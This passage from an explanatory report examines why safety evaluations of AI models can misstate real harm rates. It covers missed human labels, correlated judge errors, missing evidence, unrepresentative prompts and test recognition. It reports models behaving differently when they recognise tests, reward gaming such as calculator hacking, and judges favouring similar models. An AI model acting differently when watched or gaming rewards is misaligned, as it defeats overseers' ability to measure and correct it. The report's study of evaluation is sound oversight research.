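The corrections and checks so far assume that human labels on test responses are correct. Adding labels brings an estimate closer to the rate people would report for that test. That rate can still be wrong if people miss the harm, if nobody sees the evidence needed to recognise it, or if the model behaves differently in real use.

### When people cannot assess the output

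If people catch only some of a model's harmful responses, every correction described earlier will estimate the rate that people would report, even with a random sample of their labels. The table shows that rate for a model with a true rate of 4%, calculated using the raw-score equation with people in place of the judge.

| People's sensitivity | People's false-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
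| 90% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.6% |

The fourth row is nearly right only because the two kinds of human error almost cancel.

A more accurate judge doesn't fix errors in the human labels, and correcting its score against those labels can even make the score less accurate. Suppose 4% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge identifies all of them without false alarms, while human labelers catch only 70%. In a random sample of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 40 and the labelers confirm 28. Prediction-powered inference treats the other 12 as false alarms and subtracts 1.2 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 2.8%. If the release limit is 3%, the model would be released even though its true rate is above the limit.

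People can miss many of the errors in a text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts. In the longer texts, each marked only about 30% to 38% of what the other had marked, even when any overlap in position counted as a match. If every mark was a real error and the two people missed errors independently, each found about a third of the errors. That estimate may be too low, because some marks could be mistaken and locating an error is harder than judging a whole response, or too high, because both people probably found the obvious errors. The marks made by a language model, Gemma 3, overlapped even less with either person's.

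Expert labels are also expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by specialist cancer doctors at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. At that rate and two hours per label, 400 labels would cost $400,000, compared with $2,000 at the earlier price of $5 per label. A developer that can't pay this will have to use less qualified labellers or give experts less time, and the labellers will probably miss more errors. Even experts can be wrong. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) concludes from disagreements among three specialists that their labels should not serve as ground truth.

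Specialists could instead review only the responses on which the judge and the ordinary labellers disagree. In the example with the perfect judge, that means 12 responses in 1,000, or $12,000 at the specialist rate. But this review would not find harm that both the judge and the labellers missed.

### Blind spots that models share

Adding more judges to catch what the others miss helps less when the judges make the same errors. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of harmful responses. If they miss independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of harmful responses. But if half of each judge's misses come from one kind of harm that none of them detects, all three will miss about 10%, and a fourth judge that also cannot detect that kind of harm would hardly change this.

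Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and converted the average into a number of independent votes:

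*effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]*

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. (In the example of three judges with a shared blind spot, the correlation is 0.44.)

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

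Many of these items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with fixed correct choices. The panel scored 92.7% there, while its best member scored 95.5%.

Correlated errors between the judge and the model under test also matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because even unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer when it is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more correlated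 errors, even after accounting for shared developers and similar size. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached similar conclusions with a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability rose. The researchers also had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlations between similarity and score were 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

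These studies tested knowledge and reasoning with models that are now old, so the numbers may not carry over to safety judges, but there are signs of the same problem in safety grading. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate: Action-Graded Severity Scale for Tool-Using AI Agents*, three frontier judges agreed closely on how serious an agent's actions were (Krippendorff's alpha 0.91), but all three had trouble recognising the most serious level, in which a later step makes an earlier harmful action worse. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, tested seven open models as judges. Three produced usable verdicts but caught 2% or fewer of the failures. Such judges would agree almost perfectly because they pass nearly everything.

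A randomised audit can reveal a shared blind spot, provided people recognise the harm and read enough of the responses that every judge passed.

### When the evidence is not in the transcript

Two agents might write identical transcripts that end with "I deleted only the test files" when only one is telling the truth. Any grader who sees only the transcript must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one.

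Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges whether 1,100 claims were supported, first showing the claims alone and then adding the source documents. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and from 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Youden's index rose from about 0.15 to about 0.57. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it did little better than chance.

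In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. The judge found no error in three attempts when it had only this cautious answer. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range.

Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from theory failed, but this comparison relies only on human labels. The comparison concerns factual support, so the size of the effect could differ for safety. Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. In a test on long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In a test on news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary beside the source article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began to flag accurate sentences that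 the human summary didn't mention.

When a judge misses harm because the evidence isn't in the transcript, human labels reveal the error only if the labellers see more than the judge does. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs are harmful, but in two-fifths of those the only evidence is in files that the transcript doesn't show. If the labellers and the judge both read only the transcript, both could report 3% and agree on every run. The judge's sensitivity would then be 100% when measured against the human labels, although its true sensitivity is 60%.

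*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that look for evidence before giving a verdict, by rereading files, querying databases, rerunning steps or looking up facts. It compares five such judges and finds uneven gains, but the benchmarks it uses mostly measure preferences and so rarely reward this kind of checking. Giving human labellers the same files would also improve the labels used to measure the judge.

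### When test prompts differ from real ones

Even perfect labels describe only the responses in the test. Suppose half of the test prompts are difficult and produce harmful responses 8% of the time, while the other half are ordinary and produce them 0.1% of the time. The overall rate in the test is about 4%. If only one in 200 prompts in real use is difficult, the rate there is about 0.14%.

OpenAI built some of the safety tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but their scores are poor estimates of how often users will encounter harm.

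A developer that knows the mix of real prompts can reweight the test results to match it, but not for a kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 is of a missing kind, and half of those prompts get a harmful response. The rate of harmful responses in use then rises from 0.14% to 0.19%, and a developer can't detect the increase by labeling test responses, however many it labels. Batalis compares the problem to finding that a drug slows the growth of two lung cancer cell lines, which can be correct and still not hold for other cell lines or for patients.

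More testing helps when the test includes the right prompts but the model answers each one too few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models answered each prompt three times, and 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. A prompt that produces a failure one time in five would look safe in such a test about half the time.

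Contamination can also make a test unrepresentative, because a model may behave better on a test it has seen than on new prompts of the same kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Claude model that reviewed a draft of Anthropic's August risk report flagged that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

Test results can differ greatly from results in use even when the prompts come from real users, as when OpenAI underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

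### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which used variants of three extreme scenarios, because the model had often written that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

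Reports from 2026 suggest that the problem has grown. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more prone than earlier models to mention being evaluated. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" alongside better results on most alignment measures. It describes this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as significant and not always put into words. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

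Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and any change is harder to measure than how often the model mentions a test. But the effect on a score could be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and gives harmful responses to 0.1% of those, compared with 2% of the rest. The measured rate of harmful responses is 0.48%. If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in real use is 1.9%, about four times as high. A perfect judge, or people labelling every test response, would still report 0.48%.

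Excluding transcripts in which the model mentions a test removes only part of the error. If the model mentions the test in half of the cases it recognises, the remaining transcripts have a harmful rate of 0.73%, still far below 1.9%. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but cautions that this is far from enough. It also asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment, because a striking failure in an unrealistic test may be weak evidence about ordinary use.

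In Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity incidents, a model wrote that it believed a real environment was a simulation. A model that behaves worse when its actions appear to have no real consequences could look more dangerous in some tests than it is in use.

Developers now address models' ability to recognize tests in their safety arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses test recognition and realism under its claim that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. A more realistic test may reduce the problem, but a more accurate judge does not change what the model noticed before it responded.

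### What evidence from real use adds

Conversations with real users contain prompts that a test lacks, and they take place outside a test setting. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of AI failures, recommends sampling these conversations regularly. Evaluation failures made up only 10% of the incidents it collected, but it calls this a substantial undercount because a failed evaluation rarely causes a visible incident of its own.

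Developers have begun to collect such evidence on a large scale. OpenAI looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Anthropic said it raised its rating of alignment risk because it was less certain after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents began in tests but affected real systems, and they changed a conclusion that Anthropic's other evidence had supported.

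Confirmed incidents can also show how much people miss. A developer could mix the transcripts of 20 known incidents with ordinary ones and ask people to label them without knowing which are which. If people caught 12 of the 20, their estimated sensitivity would be about 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would still give the developer reason not to treat the labels as the truth. Known incidents may also be easier to spot than undiscovered ones.

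Much of this evidence arrives after release, when people may already have been harmed. A staged release reduces that risk. OpenAI, for example, first restricted internal use of Astra, then allowed its staff to use it more widely as a coding agent. But early users may not use the model as the public will. Some harms also never appear in a transcript, such as harm a user later causes with dangerous instructions.

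### Whether people alone would do better

Defenders of automated judging can reply that most of these problems also affect evaluation by people alone. An expert who can't assess a long piece of work will miss the same faults with or without an automated judge. Test prompts are equally unrepresentative whoever grades the responses, and a model that recognises a test usually does so from the situation, before any grading. These problems are therefore a reason not to use automated judging only where it makes them worse.

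*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. On the hardest part of its coding scheme, kappa was 0.52 between a Llama judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. Even with similar agreement, the judge's errors may differ from people's. People's mistakes may go in both directions and partly cancel in the overall rate, while a judge may consistently miss one kind of harm.

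Automated judging makes shared errors worse. In Kohli's study, panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is biased towards people, because the correct answers were defined as the majority view of 100 people. But people also didn't learn from the same data as the model being tested, so they should be less likely to share its mistakes.

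Automated judging can help narrow the gap between test and use. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated tasks drawn from its staff's use of its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. At five minutes a task, one person would need more than two years to read one model's transcripts. A developer that relied only on human reviewers would have to use far fewer tasks, and would be more likely to leave out the unusual situations in which a model fails.
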